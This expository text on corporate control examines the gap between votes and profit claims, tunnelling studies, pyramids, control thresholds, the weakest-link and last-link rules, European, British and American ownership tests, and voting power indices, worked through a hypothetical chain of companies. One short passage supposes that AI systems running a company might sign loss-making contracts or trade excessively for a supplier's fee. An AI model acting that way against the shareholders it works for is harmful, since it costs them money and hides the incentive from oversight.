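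Companies were worth more where the largest shareholder had a larger claim on profits. An increase of one standard deviation in that claim (a typical amount of variation between companies) was associated with a value more than 6.4 per cent above the average. An increase of one standard deviation in the wedge was associated with a fall in value of more than 5.3 per cent. Among companies with a wedge, the median was 15.1 points, and Claessens and colleagues found a clear discount only above that level. Operator's wedge of 22.8 points would put it in the discounted group.

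Pyramids, cross-holdings and dual-class shares were each associated with lower company values, but none of the three results was statistically significant by itself, so the discount could not be attributed to any one device. The discount was clearest in family-controlled companies.

The study covers only one year, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. An owner who thought his company overpriced might sell many of his shares while keeping the votes. The wedge between his voting rights and cash-flow rights would widen and the price would later fall, even if he had taken nothing from the other shareholders. Claessens and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because owners in the region rarely changed their stakes quickly. That seems fair, but weaker businesses may still have been more likely to end up inside such structures.

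### Looking for the missing money in India

Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan, in *Ferreting Out Tunneling* (2002), looked for tunnelling more directly. When an industry has a good year, a company in it should earn more for reasons unrelated to its owners' actions. If the controlling family is draining the company, some of that extra profit should show up instead in other companies where the family has a larger financial stake.

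They used about 18,600 annual records of Indian companies from 1989 to 1999. They predicted each company's profit from its assets and the average return of the other companies in its industry, then compared the prediction with its reported profit. For every extra rupee of profit predicted from the industry's performance, companies outside business groups earned about 1.05 rupees more, while companies inside groups earned about 0.75 rupees more.

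Within the groups, more money went missing from companies in which the directors owned smaller stakes. Some of it seemed to reappear elsewhere in the group. A company's profits rose when its sister companies had a good year, and the effect came mainly from sisters in which the directors had low stakes. This suggests that the companies were not simply helping each other through bad years, because then money should flow in both directions. Bertrand and colleagues estimated that more than a quarter of each extra rupee disappeared from companies where the family's financial stake was low.

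Operating profits showed little sign of tunnelling. The money seemed to move through other items in the accounts, such as interest and written-off debts. The press had already reported cases that would fit this pattern, such as Kalyani Steels, which had put over two-thirds of its net worth into sister companies and earned less than 1 per cent a year on those investments.

One weakness of the study is its incomplete measure of cash-flow rights. It had no data on stakes that families held through other companies, so it used the directors' own shareholdings instead. If a family owned 10 per cent of each of two companies, and the second owned 40 per cent of the first, the family's true stake in the first would be 14 per cent, but this method would record 10. Bertrand and colleagues argue that such errors would tend to hide tunnelling, since they blur the difference between high-stake and low-stake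 companies.

Siegel and Choudhury (2012), in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups*, raised more serious objections. The database had then dropped the past records of companies that later failed. With those records restored and wider coverage, they had more than 47,000 records for the same years. They added that many Indian companies disclosed insiders' exact stakes only when they chose to, and that the earlier study treated several years of data from one company as independent.

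Siegel and Choudhury also offer an innocent explanation for the missing money. A company that mainly resells finished goods can sell more in a good year without much extra cost, while one that makes something complicated has to spend more to meet demand. Indian group companies did more of this complicated work, so their profits would rise less in a good year even if nobody took anything. Once Siegel and Choudhury allowed for this, the original finding reversed, and they concluded that most Indian groups were not devices for theft, though a minority of owners did expropriate investors.

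The data leave out failures and have patchy ownership figures, which are faults whether or not the argument about costs is right. Following a windfall through a group is still a clever method, but the estimate of a quarter of each rupee is not safe to rely on.

### Pyramids as a source of money

In a pyramid where each company owns only part of the next, the controller's share of the profits falls with every layer. Masulis, Pham and Zein report in the 2009 version of *Family Business Groups around the World* that investment, funding from within the group and company value all rise towards the bottom of a pyramid. If a small financial stake by the controller lowers a company's value, value should fall towards the bottom instead.

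Masulis, Pham and Zein (2011) argue that families build pyramids partly to raise money. In the published version of their study, which covered 28,635 companies in 45 countries, they found that family groups, especially pyramids, were more common where capital was hard to get. A risky new company in such a country may struggle to attract outside investors, but an established company in the same group can invest some of its profits in the new one and lend it its reputation. The established company will want a good deal of control in return, much as a venture capitalist would.

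*Pyramids* (2008), a preliminary draft, addresses the fact that group companies were on average worth less than independent ones. Businesses with excellent prospects can often raise money alone, so those that join a group may have been less valuable to begin with. After adjusting for this, the draft finds that belonging to a group raised a company's value. It also finds that a company was worth more when its immediate parent held a larger stake. If that is right, outside investors in Operator should care more about Middle's 30 per cent than about Ana's 7.2 per cent.

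A high value at the bottom of a pyramid doesn't prove that the controller treats minority shareholders well. The draft describes these companies as investing heavily and needing a lot of capital, and shareholders may be paying for growth while still expecting to lose some of it to the family. The 2009 version also found that performance fell where groups added dual-class shares or cross-holdings. This may be because those devices widen the wedge without bringing in new money from a parent company.

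For anyone investigating a single company, the wedge is a reason to look closely at transactions such as loans and asset sales between Operator and Holding, but it isn't evidence that anything improper has happened.

### A decision-maker with no stake in the profits

In Bebchuk and colleagues' formula, (1 − α) ÷ α grows without limit as α approaches zero, so a controller with all the votes and almost no claim on profits would sacrifice nearly any amount of the shareholders' money for a small private benefit. But if α is exactly zero and she has no private benefit to gain, every project is worth the same to her, and the model can't be used to predict her choice. A trustee or a salaried director without shares is in roughly this position. Their behavior depends on their pay, their legal duties, and whether anyone can dismiss them.

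The AI systems that run Operator own no shares and have no votes, so their wedge is zero minus zero, or zero. Ana's wedge at Holding is also zero, but hers is informative because she has 60 per cent of the votes and bears 60 per cent of any loss she causes there. The systems' wedge shows only that they are not shareholders. They may still be making most of the decisions, which the wedge doesn't capture because it measures control by votes.

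A zero stake also does not show that the systems will neglect the shareholders. Their behaviour depends largely on how their developers trained them and what Operator has instructed them to do. A system told to maximise profit might, if it reliably followed that instruction, choose projects much as a sole owner would. A system told to increase sales might sign contracts that lose money. The extra sales then take the place of the private benefit in the formula, even if no person gains from them.

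A person or company can sometimes profit from a firm's decisions without owning any of its shares. Suppose the supplier of Operator's systems earns a fee on every transaction and has designed them to trade often. The supplier then profits from decisions that cost Operator's shareholders money. An investigator would have to read the supply contract to find that incentive, because the fee doesn't change Ana's 7.2 per cent of the profits or Middle's 30 per cent of the votes.

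## Setting a threshold and applying the weakest-link rule

Ana can direct Middle's votes at Operator only if Holding, with its 40 per cent, controls Middle. The share registers don't show whether it does, because Holding would win any vote at Middle in which fewer than 80 per cent of the shares took part but would lose if every other shareholder voted against it. An investigator who has to name a controller therefore picks a *control threshold*, the voting stake above which she counts a shareholder as controlling. Economists have mostly used 10 or 20 per cent, while lawmakers often prefer 25 or 50.

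### From a threshold to a named controller

The procedure that La Porta and colleagues used comes down to six steps:

1. Choose a threshold.
2. List everyone who holds votes in the company at the bottom of the chain, treating people who vote together as one holder.
3. For each holder that is itself a company, look for a shareholder with more than the threshold share of its votes. If there is one, move up to that shareholder and look again. If there isn't, the chain ends there.
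4. Give the person or body at the top of each chain a control figure, which is the block of votes that the chain delivers in the bottom company.
5. Add together the blocks that lead to the same person, along with any votes that person holds directly.
6. If the total is above the threshold, that person is the ultimate controller. If several people qualify, choose the one with the largest total. If nobody does, the company is *widely held*.

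At a 20 per cent threshold, the investigator starts with Middle's 30 per cent of Operator, which passes. Holding has 40 per cent of Middle and Ana has 60 per cent of Holding, so those links pass too. Nobody controls Ana, so the chain ends with her. Her control figure is that of the weakest link, 30 per cent, so she is Operator's ultimate controller.

At a 50 per cent threshold, the chain ends at Middle because Holding's 40 per cent stake in Middle is too small. Middle's stake in Operator is also below 50 per cent, so Operator is widely held, though Ana still controls Holding.

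The answer changes only when the threshold reaches one of the stakes in the chain:

| Threshold | Companies Ana controls |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | Holding, Middle and Operator |
| 30% to just under 40% | Holding and Middle |
| 40% to just under 60% | Holding |
| 60% or more | None |

An investigator could file this table instead of a single name. A colleague who needed a different threshold could find the answer in it without repeating the search.

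La Porta and colleagues chose 20 per cent because they thought it was usually enough for effective control. As evidence, they reported that a member of the controlling family was chief executive or held some form of chairmanship in at least 69 per cent of the large family-controlled companies. They added a 10 per cent threshold partly because most countries made shareholders disclose stakes of that size.

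Under Delaware's default attendance rule, a shareholder with 20 per cent can never by itself cast most of the votes at a meeting. To fill the board, it needs some other shareholders to support it or its opponents to be divided.

### Adding up several chains

Without the fifth step, an investigator can miss a controller. Tayem (2022), in *Ownership, Control, Group Affiliations, and Wealth Concentration*, traced 237 companies listed in Jordan, including Cairo Amman Bank. The Al-Masri family owned four of the bank's five main corporate shareholders and controlled the fifth. Altogether, the family was entitled to 33 per cent of the bank's profits. But the bank's largest direct shareholder, a private company, held only 11 per cent, so the bank looks widely held at a 20 per cent threshold.

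The threshold can determine which blocks of shares the investigator may add together. For Korean business groups, La Porta and colleagues used ownership figures from 1984, because other sources conflicted and Korean scholars told them these were the best. In those figures, Lee Kun-Hee, whom they name as the Samsung group's chairman, held 8.3 per cent of Samsung Electronics and 15 per cent of the insurer Samsung Life, which held another 8.7 per cent of Samsung Electronics. At a 10 per cent threshold, he controlled Samsung Life, so the two blocks together gave him 17 per cent and made him the controller of Samsung Electronics. At 20 per cent, he did not control Samsung Life, so only his own 8.3 per cent counted, and La Porta and colleagues recorded Samsung Electronics as widely held.

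Tayem describes a stricter version, in which every link has to meet the threshold. Neither of Lee's blocks would then count even at 10 per cent, because both are smaller. So two investigators could both report using "a 10 per cent threshold" and disagree about who controlled Samsung Electronics.

Adding chains can also count the same votes twice. Lee held 14.1 per cent of the food company Cheil Jedang, which held 11.5 per cent of Samsung Life. At a 10 per cent threshold this is another chain from Lee to Samsung Electronics, but it passes through the same 8.7 per cent block held by Samsung Life. An investigator who added 8.7 once for each chain would credit Lee with votes that don't exist. She should instead combine the chains at Samsung Life, where they meet. Lee then has 26.5 per cent of Samsung Life, and its block in Samsung Electronics counts once.

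Cheil Jedang also held 3.2 per cent of Samsung Electronics directly. Those votes are separate, so she should add them, which brings Lee's total to 20.2 per cent. That would pass a 20 per cent threshold, but only through links that are below 20 per cent.

### Where the search ends

A chain often ends at a company instead of a person. Deutsche Bank held 24.4 per cent of the car maker Daimler-Benz, and the largest shareholder in Deutsche Bank held only 5 per cent of the bank. La Porta and colleagues therefore classified Daimler-Benz as ultimately controlled by a widely held financial institution.

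Lowering the threshold can replace one controller with another. Suppose company B owns 23 per cent of company A, and Clara owns 19 per cent of B. At a threshold of 20 per cent, A's controller is B, a widely held company, but at 10 per cent it is Clara. When La Porta and colleagues lowered their threshold from 20 to 10 per cent, the proportion of large companies controlled by a widely held corporation fell from 5 to 3.7 per cent, even though more companies had a controller of some kind.

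Some researchers deliberately stop tracing ownership before they reach a person. The Saudi conglomerate Al Barakah Group held 66 per cent of Jordan's Islamic Bank, and Sheikh Saleh Kamel held 74 per cent of Al Barakah. Tayem recorded the group as the bank's controller because foreign owners were a separate category in the study. This works for measuring how much of Jordan's corporate wealth foreigners control, but a compliance officer would need to keep tracing, because the law requires the name of a person.

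### The last link and the weakest link

Researchers often confuse two ways of calculating the control figure in the fourth step. La Porta and colleagues use the *last-link rule*, which sets control equal to the final voting stake in the chain if every higher link passes the threshold. The *weakest-link rule* sets control equal to the smallest voting stake in the chain.

La Porta and colleagues give an example in which an individual has 27 per cent of one company, which has 43 per cent of another. The control figure for the second company is 43 per cent by the last-link rule and 27 per cent by the weakest-link rule. Both stakes are above the 20 per cent threshold, so the individual controls the second company under either rule.

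Tayem uses the weakest-link rule, which takes the smallest stake in each chain and adds the results, and credits it both to La Porta and colleagues and to the East Asian work of Claessens, Djankov and Lang. The credit to La Porta and colleagues is a mistake, because their published definition gives the controller the whole of the last block, which is the last-link rule. The two rules are easy to confuse because they give the same answer whenever the last stake is also the smallest, as in Ana's chain, where both give her 30 per cent of Operator. If her chain ran in the opposite order, with 30 per cent of Holding, then 40 and then 60, the last-link rule would give her 60 per cent of Operator and the weakest-link rule would give her 30.

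The two rules also give different results for real companies. The Li family held 35 per cent of Cheung Kong, which held 43.9 per cent of Hutchison Whampoa. Under the weakest-link rule, the family has 35 per cent of Hutchison, the smaller of the two stakes. Under the other rule, it has Cheung Kong's full 43.9 per cent.

In a single chain, the choice of rule does not affect who the controller is. If every link is above 20 per cent, the smallest one is too, and if any link falls short, the chain fails under both rules. With several chains, the rules can lead to different controllers, at least if the investigator adds up the weakest links without testing each link first. Suppose Ana holds 15 per cent of each of two companies, and each company holds 15 per cent of Operator. Adding the weakest links gives her 30 per cent, which makes her the controller at a 20 per cent threshold. Under the last-link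 rule she is credited with nothing, because she controls neither company in between.

The last-link figure is easier to defend as a count of votes. In the example with 27 and 43 per cent, the middle company's board casts 43 per cent of the votes at the lower company's meeting, and nobody casts 27 per cent. The weakest-link figure may be more useful as a rough guide to how secure the controller is, since a rival could take over the 43 per cent block by outvoting a 27 per cent shareholder one level up. It also avoids the sudden jump that occurs under the last-link rule when someone's stake in the middle company rises from 19 to 21 per cent, and they go from controlling no votes in the lower company to controlling 43 per cent of them. The economists Edwards and Weichenrieder have questioned whether the weakest link measures control at all.

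The choice of rule has a large effect on the wedge. The individual in the example is entitled to 0.27 × 0.43, or 11.6 per cent, of the lower company's profits, so the wedge is 31.4 percentage points by the last-link rule and 15.4 by the weakest-link rule. A company's wedge can be compared with the figures in a study only if both are calculated in the same way.

### How much the threshold changes the results

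La Porta and colleagues applied both thresholds to two groups of companies in 27 wealthy economies, using data mostly from 1995 and 1996. One group contained the 20 largest listed companies in each economy. The other contained up to ten companies worth just over $500 million. The figures below are averages across the economies, in per cent:

| Controller | Large, 20% threshold | Large, 10% threshold | Medium, 20% threshold | Medium, 10% threshold |
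|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (widely held) | 36 | 24 | 24 | 11 |
| Family | 30 | 35 | 45 | 53 |
| State | 18 | 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Other | 15 | 21 | 16 | 21 |

Lowering the threshold cuts the share of widely held companies by a third among large companies and by more than half among medium ones. Looking at smaller companies has about the same effect, so a figure for how common widely held companies are means little unless the threshold and company size are both given.

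The effect also varies greatly between countries. At both thresholds, 80 per cent of large American companies were widely held. In Japan the proportion fell from 90 to 50 per cent, largely because of business groups such as Mitsui, four of whose members together held 12.1 per cent of Toyota. Among medium-sized British companies it fell from 60 to 10 per cent, so whether most of them count as widely held depends on whether a stake of, say, 15 per cent is treated as control.

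Comparisons between groups of countries depended less on the threshold. With a 20 per cent threshold, 48 per cent of large companies were widely held in countries whose laws protected small shareholders well, against 27 per cent elsewhere. With a 10 per cent threshold, the figures were 34 and 16 per cent. La Porta and colleagues suggest that owners in countries with strong protection have less to fear from losing control and can sell shares at a good price. The gap for large companies is of borderline statistical significance, but the gap for medium-sized companies at the 20 per cent threshold, 38 against 13 per cent, is clearer. Later researchers disagree even on the basic correlations, partly because they have studied different samples of companies and countries.

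*The separation of ownership and control in East Asian Corporations* (Claessens, Djankov and Lang, 2000) covers 2,980 companies in nine East Asian economies. A single shareholder controlled more than two-thirds of them. The gap between the controlling shareholder's share of votes and share of profits was widest in family-controlled companies and small ones, and managers of companies with a controller tended to be the controller's relatives. An earlier version, *Who controls East Asian corporations?*, covers the same number of companies but gives the share with a single controller as "more than half". The two statements are compatible, but the earlier one alone could suggest a much more even split.

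In *The Ultimate Ownership of Western European Corporations*, Faccio and Lang (2002) traced the ownership of 5,232 companies in 13 countries. Families controlled about 44 per cent of them, and about 37 per cent were widely held. State control mattered mainly among larger companies in certain countries. Tayem reads the study as showing that European companies made little use of pyramids and cross-holdings.

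The threshold makes much less difference in Jordan, where families controlled about 67 per cent of listed companies and foreigners about 25 per cent. Tayem found that the largest owner was entitled to less than 10 per cent of the profits in only 17 of the 237 companies. When most controllers have very large stakes, nearly any reasonable threshold is low enough to identify them.

### Ana's chain under European and British law

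Lawmakers who attach duties to ownership must also choose a threshold and a rule for chains. The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation (Regulation 2024/1624), which applies from 10 July 2027, has two tests for identifying a company's beneficial owners. Under the ownership test, a person qualifies with 25 per cent or more of the company. The investigator multiplies the stakes along each chain and adds the results, as in the calculation of cash-flow rights. Ana has 24 per cent of Middle and 7.2 per cent of Operator, so she is not a beneficial owner of either company under this test.

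The other test is control, which means holding more than half of the shares or votes, or being able to impose decisions by other means, such as a right to appoint most of the board. The regulation also covers chains with control at one level and ownership at another. A person who controls one company is a beneficial owner of the next company in the chain if the first owns at least 25 per cent of it. Ana controls Holding, and Holding owns 40 per cent of Middle, so she is a beneficial owner of Middle after all.

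Shareholdings alone do not make Ana a beneficial owner of Operator, because nobody has a majority of Middle. If an investigator showed that Holding controlled Middle by other means, she would qualify through Middle's 30 per cent stake in Operator.

Britain's register of people with significant control uses something close to a last-link rule, with two thresholds. Under the Companies Act 2006, a person indirectly holds a block of shares if a majority stake, or an unbroken chain of majority stakes, connects her to the company that owns the block. The whole block then counts as hers, and if it is more than 25 per cent of a company's shares, she has significant control of that company. Ana has a majority stake in Holding, so she counts as holding all of Holding's 40 per cent of Middle. Holding doesn't have a majority stake in Middle, so the chain breaks there and she doesn't count as holding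 any of Operator.

If Middle were a foreign private company, Operator's entry in the register would probably name nobody. But the Act also treats a company as having a majority stake in another if it actually exercises dominant influence over it, so Ana might still qualify if Holding's 40 per cent stake regularly let it decide what Middle did.

### The American 50 per cent rules

The US Treasury can block the property of people under sanctions, which stops anyone subject to American law from dealing with it. Under the Treasury's 50 per cent rule, as the Federal Register (2025) summarises it, the block generally extends to any company in which blocked persons together own a stake of half or more, directly or indirectly. If Ana were under sanctions, the block would extend to Holding, but not to Middle, in which Holding has a 40 per cent stake, or to Operator.

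In September 2025 the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, adopted a similar *affiliates rule*. The bureau keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to which exporters generally need a licence to send certain goods. Previously a listing did not cover legally separate subsidiaries, so a listed company could keep buying through a new subsidiary until the bureau listed that one too. The affiliates rule automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties.

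In an example in the Federal Register notice, Company A owns 35 per cent of Company C, Company B owns 15 per cent, and both A and B are on the list. Together they own half of C, so the rule covers C, and exporters must follow the stricter of the two owners' licence terms, regardless of which owner has the larger share. C owns 50 per cent of Company D, so the rule covers D as well.

Multiplying the stakes would give A and B only 25 per cent of D between them. The bureau doesn't multiply, so a restriction can pass down a chain of 50 per cent stakes without weakening. After seven such layers, the listed owner at the top would have a claim on less than 1 per cent of the bottom company's profits, but the rule would still apply. If a listed party instead owned 49 per cent of that company directly, and no other listed party owned any of it, the rule would not apply.

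If Holding were on the Entity List, neither Middle nor Operator would be covered automatically. But the bureau treats a significant minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign that calls for further checks. An exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but can't find out how much must resolve the question, obtain a licence or find an applicable exception before shipping.

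The rule is not currently in force. In November 2025, following a trade agreement with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that on the day the suspension was due to end, the bureau extended it through 10 January 2027 without changing the rule. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* instead gives 10 January as the day the rule starts. The new date matches the extension of the trade truce, so the rule's future may depend more on relations with China than on arguments about ownership.

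The table below compares the tests, using only the share numbers:

| Test | Does it connect Ana to Middle? | Does it connect Ana to Operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Last-link or weakest-link rule, 20% threshold | Yes, with 40% | Yes, with 30% |
| Last-link or weakest-link rule, 50% threshold | No | No |
| EU ownership test, at least 25% | No, 24% | No, 7.2% |
| EU test combining control and ownership | Yes | No |
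| UK significant control | Yes, with 40% | No |
| US 50 per cent rules, if Ana or Holding were a restricted party | No | No |

Only the economists' 20 per cent threshold connects Ana to Operator. A researcher using that threshold could reasonably list her as Operator's ultimate controller, while Operator's bank, the British registrar and an American exporter could all correctly leave her out.

The legal tests can also disagree. If Ana owned 30 per cent of Operator directly, she would be its beneficial owner in the EU and have significant control in Britain, but American sanctions against her would not extend to it. If instead she owned 60 per cent of Holding, which owned exactly half of Middle, which owned exactly half of Operator, the sanctions would extend to all three companies. But she would not be Operator's beneficial owner in the EU based on shareholdings alone, because half is not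 a majority and her stake, multiplied along the chain, is only 15 per cent.

### Why one rule would not suit every purpose

A bank that misses an owner may be handling a criminal's money, while identifying one too many only adds some paperwork. It is therefore sensible for money-laundering checks to have a fairly low threshold and more than one way to qualify as an owner. Multiplying the stakes identifies people with a large share of the profits but can miss someone like Ana, so the EU needs a control test as well. Even then, five partners with 20 per cent each would all fall below the ownership threshold.

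Under the American rules, a company that reaches the ownership threshold may lose its suppliers or access to its own money. Exporters are strictly liable, so the government can penalise them even for an honest mistake. They need a test they can apply using ownership records, and "at least half" is much easier to check than "able to impose decisions". The bureau chose 50 per cent mainly because exporters already used that figure for Treasury sanctions, and it asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower. It expected the change to the Entity List to produce only about 170 extra licence applications a year. That estimate doesn't include the work of checking who owns the customers who turn out not to require a licence.

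Owners can avoid such a clear threshold because they know where it is. A listed company that owns 50 per cent of a subsidiary could sell 1 per cent to a friend and carry on much as before. National Law Review explains that the rule is based on ownership, not control, so board seats or management rights would not automatically bring the subsidiary back under it. The bureau can still list the subsidiary by name, but then it is again dealing with subsidiaries one at a time, which the rule was supposed to end.

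Some rules depend more on where the top of the chain is than on the size of anyone's stake. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule, released on 16 November 2026, on chips for data centres abroad. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or certain other places. Operator might rent that much computing power to run its AI systems. If a 20 per cent stake were enough to make a company a parent, Operator's ultimate parent would be Holding, and the location of Holding's headquarters could decide whether the chips needed a licence. If a parent had to hold a majority, Operator would have no parent and only its own headquarters would matter.

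Economists can use a rougher rule. La Porta and colleagues compared hundreds of companies, so treating every company alike mattered more than identifying each one's controller correctly. They could also repeat the analysis with a 10 per cent threshold to see what changed.

A small investor in Operator who suspects that it is selling assets too cheaply to Holding has only one company to check, so a threshold of 20 per cent, or even 10, would suit her better than any of the legal tests. A 30 per cent block may well be enough to choose Operator's board, and if she wrongly concludes that Ana controls Operator, she has lost only the time she spent reading the accounts.

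## Checking the result when a company has several large shareholders

Middle's 30 per cent may be enough to choose Operator's board, but only because nobody else has more than 1 per cent. If two other shareholders had 25 and 20 per cent, they could together outvote Middle. The weakest-link rule, which sets control equal to the smallest stake in the chain, would still give Ana 30 per cent control of Operator. An investigator who finds several large shareholders therefore needs to check how much control each block gives its holder.

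### What the weakest link misses

*Control rights, pyramids, and the measurement of ownership concentration* (Edwards and Weichenrieder, 2009) compares two owners. One has 26 per cent of a company that holds 25 per cent of a second company. The other has 90 per cent of a company that also holds 25 per cent of a second company. The weakest-link rule gives both owners 25 per cent, although the one with 90 per cent can't be outvoted at the company in the middle and the one with 26 per cent easily could be. The rule also gives 25 per cent to someone who holds that stake directly and to someone at the top of four links of 25 per cent each, who might be outvoted at any level. The last-link rule doesn't solve this, because at a 20 per cent threshold it gives 25 per cent in all four cases.

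The figures for different owners may also add up to more than the whole company. In another of their examples, two companies each own half of a third company. The first has owners with 25 and 75 per cent, and the second has owners with 60 and 40 per cent. The weakest-link rule gives these four people 25, 50, 50 and 40 per cent of the third company, a total of 165 per cent.

Some researchers avoid this by dividing control equally among all the owners who meet the threshold. If a family owns 30 per cent of a company and a corporation owns 10 per cent, each gets half the control at a 10 per cent threshold, but the family gets all of it at a 20 per cent threshold. Edwards and Weichenrieder object that the corporation is assigned too much control at the lower threshold and too little at the higher one.

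Thresholds have a similar problem even without a chain. Edwards and Weichenrieder (2004), in *How Weak Is the Weakest-Link Principle?*, imagine an owner with 21 per cent of a company. A 20 per cent threshold makes her the controller regardless of who holds the other shares. She may well win shareholder votes if small investors hold the rest, but three other shareholders with 9 per cent each could outvote her together.

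### Counting how often a shareholder decides the vote

Edwards and Weichenrieder propose using a *voting power index*, which measures how often a shareholder's votes decide the outcome, given the sizes of the other shareholders' blocks. They consider the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices.

Suppose a company has three shareholders, with 45, 35 and 20 per cent, and decides by simple majority. To calculate the Shapley-Shubik index, we imagine the shareholders joining the "yes" side one at a time, in every possible order, and note whose votes first produce a majority. No shareholder has a majority alone, but any two do, so the second to join always decides the vote. Each shareholder comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a third of the power, even though their stakes range from 20 to 45 per cent.

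The Banzhaf index counts, for each shareholder, the winning groups that would lose if that shareholder left, without regard to the order in which members join. Any two shareholders can win, but only together, while a group of all three would still win if any one left. Each shareholder is therefore essential to two groups, and each again has a third of the power.

If the shareholder with 45 per cent instead faces 55 others with 1 per cent each, her Shapley-Shubik power rises from 33 to 80 per cent, although her stake hasn't changed.

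Ana's chain has countless small investors at each level, and the calculation for that case is short. At Operator, the small investors hold 70 per cent. Middle's 30 per cent decides the vote if it joins after small investors with 20 per cent have joined but before they reach 50 per cent. That is 30 of the 70 percentage points, so Middle's power is 30 ÷ 70, or 42.9 per cent. In general, a single large shareholder with a stake x below one half has a power of

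x ÷ (1 − x).

Holding's 40 per cent of Middle has a power of 66.7 per cent by the same formula. Ana's 60 per cent of Holding is a majority, so her power there is 100 per cent. Edwards and Weichenrieder multiply the figures along the chain, which for Ana's power at Operator gives

1 × 0.667 × 0.429 = 0.286, or about 28.6 per cent.

This is close to the weakest-link figure of 30 per cent only by coincidence. If small investors hold all the other shares, the owner with 26 per cent of the middle company has a power of 11.7 per cent in the bottom company, and the owner with 90 per cent has 33.3 per cent. The person at the top of a chain of four 25 per cent holdings has only 1.2 per cent.

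The index also shows a wedge where a count of votes shows none. Ana has 60 per cent of both the votes and the profits at Holding, but she wins every ordinary vote. If her control is counted as 100 per cent, her wedge is 40 percentage points instead of zero.

Edwards and Weichenrieder acknowledge that multiplying is a shortcut. The true Shapley-Shubik index for a whole chain generally differs from the product of the figures at each level, and in Ana's case the difference is large. If everyone in the chain joins in a single random order, her power at Operator is 42.9 per cent, the same as Middle's. This is because she needs only a sixth of Middle's small investors to win a vote at Middle, and at least that many will have joined by the time Middle's block could decide a vote at Operator.

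The Banzhaf index can properly be multiplied along a chain, but it gives Ana 100 per cent. It counts every possible combination of "yes" and "no" votes equally, as if each small investor tossed a coin. Operator has so many of them that their votes would split almost exactly 35 to 35, so Middle's 30 per cent would always decide the vote. Holding would always decide the vote at Middle for the same reason.

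The Banzhaf index gives even a shareholder with 5 per cent all the power if countless small investors hold the rest. If the rest is held by 190 investors with half a per cent each, chance can still move their combined vote by several points, and the shareholder's Banzhaf figure drops to 5.9 per cent. The Shapley-Shubik figure hardly changes, at 5.3 per cent in the first case and 5.2 in the second. An investigator seldom knows exactly how many small investors there are, so the Banzhaf index is a poor choice for most listed companies.

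### Who led at Linotype-Hell?

These methods can give different answers about which shareholder has the most control, as well as how large its lead is. In the early 1990s, the engineering group Siemens held 33.3 per cent of the German company Linotype-Hell, a company called Frega held 16.7 per cent, and small investors held the other half. The Siemens family owned 10 per cent of Siemens, whose other shares were also widely spread. Commerzbank owned 40 per cent of Frega, and three other owners had 20 per cent each.

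| Method | Siemens family | Commerzbank | Each of Frega's other owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, applied to each chain | 10% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Shapley-Shubik, multiplied | 4.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| Banzhaf | 100% | 0% | 0% |

For the Shapley-Shubik row, Edwards and Weichenrieder first calculate the power of the two direct shareholders. Siemens has 44.4 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent it would have if small investors held Frega's shares, and Frega has 11.1 per cent. The Siemens family has 11.1 per cent of the power at Siemens, and Commerzbank has half the power at Frega. Multiplying the figures along each chain puts the bank slightly ahead of the family.

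The Banzhaf calculation starts with the small investors splitting evenly, 25 to 25. Siemens then always wins, because its block is larger than Frega's. The family likewise wins every vote at Siemens, so the calculation gives the family all the control and Commerzbank none.

Edwards and Weichenrieder also say that, under the method of La Porta and colleagues, the Siemens family would count as Linotype-Hell's controller at both a 10 and a 20 per cent threshold. The 20 per cent result looks like a mistake, since the family's stake in Siemens is too small to meet that threshold. The search should stop at Siemens itself, a widely held company with a third of Linotype-Hell's votes.

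They consider the Shapley-Shubik result plausible because it is hard to say whether the family or the bank had more control. But the calculation assigns 39.5 of Siemens's 44.4 points to Siemens's small shareholders, who were unlikely to act together on Linotype-Hell. Siemens's managers would normally have decided how to cast its votes. An investigator asking who could choose Linotype-Hell's board would do better to name Siemens first, then look for evidence of whether the family could tell those managers what to do.

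### Testing the measures on German companies

Edwards and Weichenrieder also tested the measures on real companies, in two stages. The 2004 working paper covers 97 of the largest listed German companies outside finance, at the end of 1991. The published version of 2009 covers 207 companies over 1991 to 1993. In both, they measured the largest owner's control first from direct shareholdings and then by tracing the chains upward. The averages, in per cent, were:

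| Measure of control | 97 companies, direct | 97 companies, traced | 207 companies, direct | 207 companies, traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes (weakest link when traced) | 47.2 | 47.8 | 57.6 | 51.4 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 65.5 | 64.1 | 78.3 | 69.1 |
| Banzhaf | 81.5 | 80.7 | not used | not used |

In the first sample, tracing barely changed the average, even though the largest direct shareholder in 27 of the 97 companies (28 per cent) was itself a company with large owners. The choice of measure mattered far more. In the larger sample, tracing lowered the largest owner's measured control by six to nine points. One likely reason is that more companies had chains to trace, as the largest direct shareholder was a company with large owners in 39 per cent of the yearly records.

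Edwards and Weichenrieder then asked which measure best explained the market value of a company's shares relative to its accounts. Like Claessens and colleagues in their East Asian study, they expected this value to be lower where the largest owner had more control and higher where that owner had a larger claim on profits. But more control could also raise the value, since a powerful owner can monitor the managers more closely.

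In the 1991 data, direct votes and the Shapley-Shubik index mostly gave the expected pattern, but the Banzhaf index did not. Edwards and Weichenrieder also checked whether each measure explained something that the others missed. The traced Shapley-Shubik index did better than the traced weakest-link figures, but a simple count of direct votes explained something the index did not. Every measure failed clearly against at least one other, so Edwards and Weichenrieder concluded that none was fully adequate.

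The published study makes a more convincing comparison because it follows each company over three years, so lasting differences between companies can't produce the result. When Edwards and Weichenrieder measured control by the weakest-link rule, neither the largest owner's control nor their claim on profits had a detectable effect on the company's value. With four of the five other measures, value was lower when the largest owner had more control and higher when they had a larger claim on profits, though some of these estimates were weak.

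The fifth was a traced Shapley-Shubik index that assumed a 75 per cent majority, which German law usually requires for decisions such as mergers. Under this rule, Ana's power at Holding would fall from 100 to 62.5 per cent because she would sometimes lack the extra support she needed. The results were hard to interpret.

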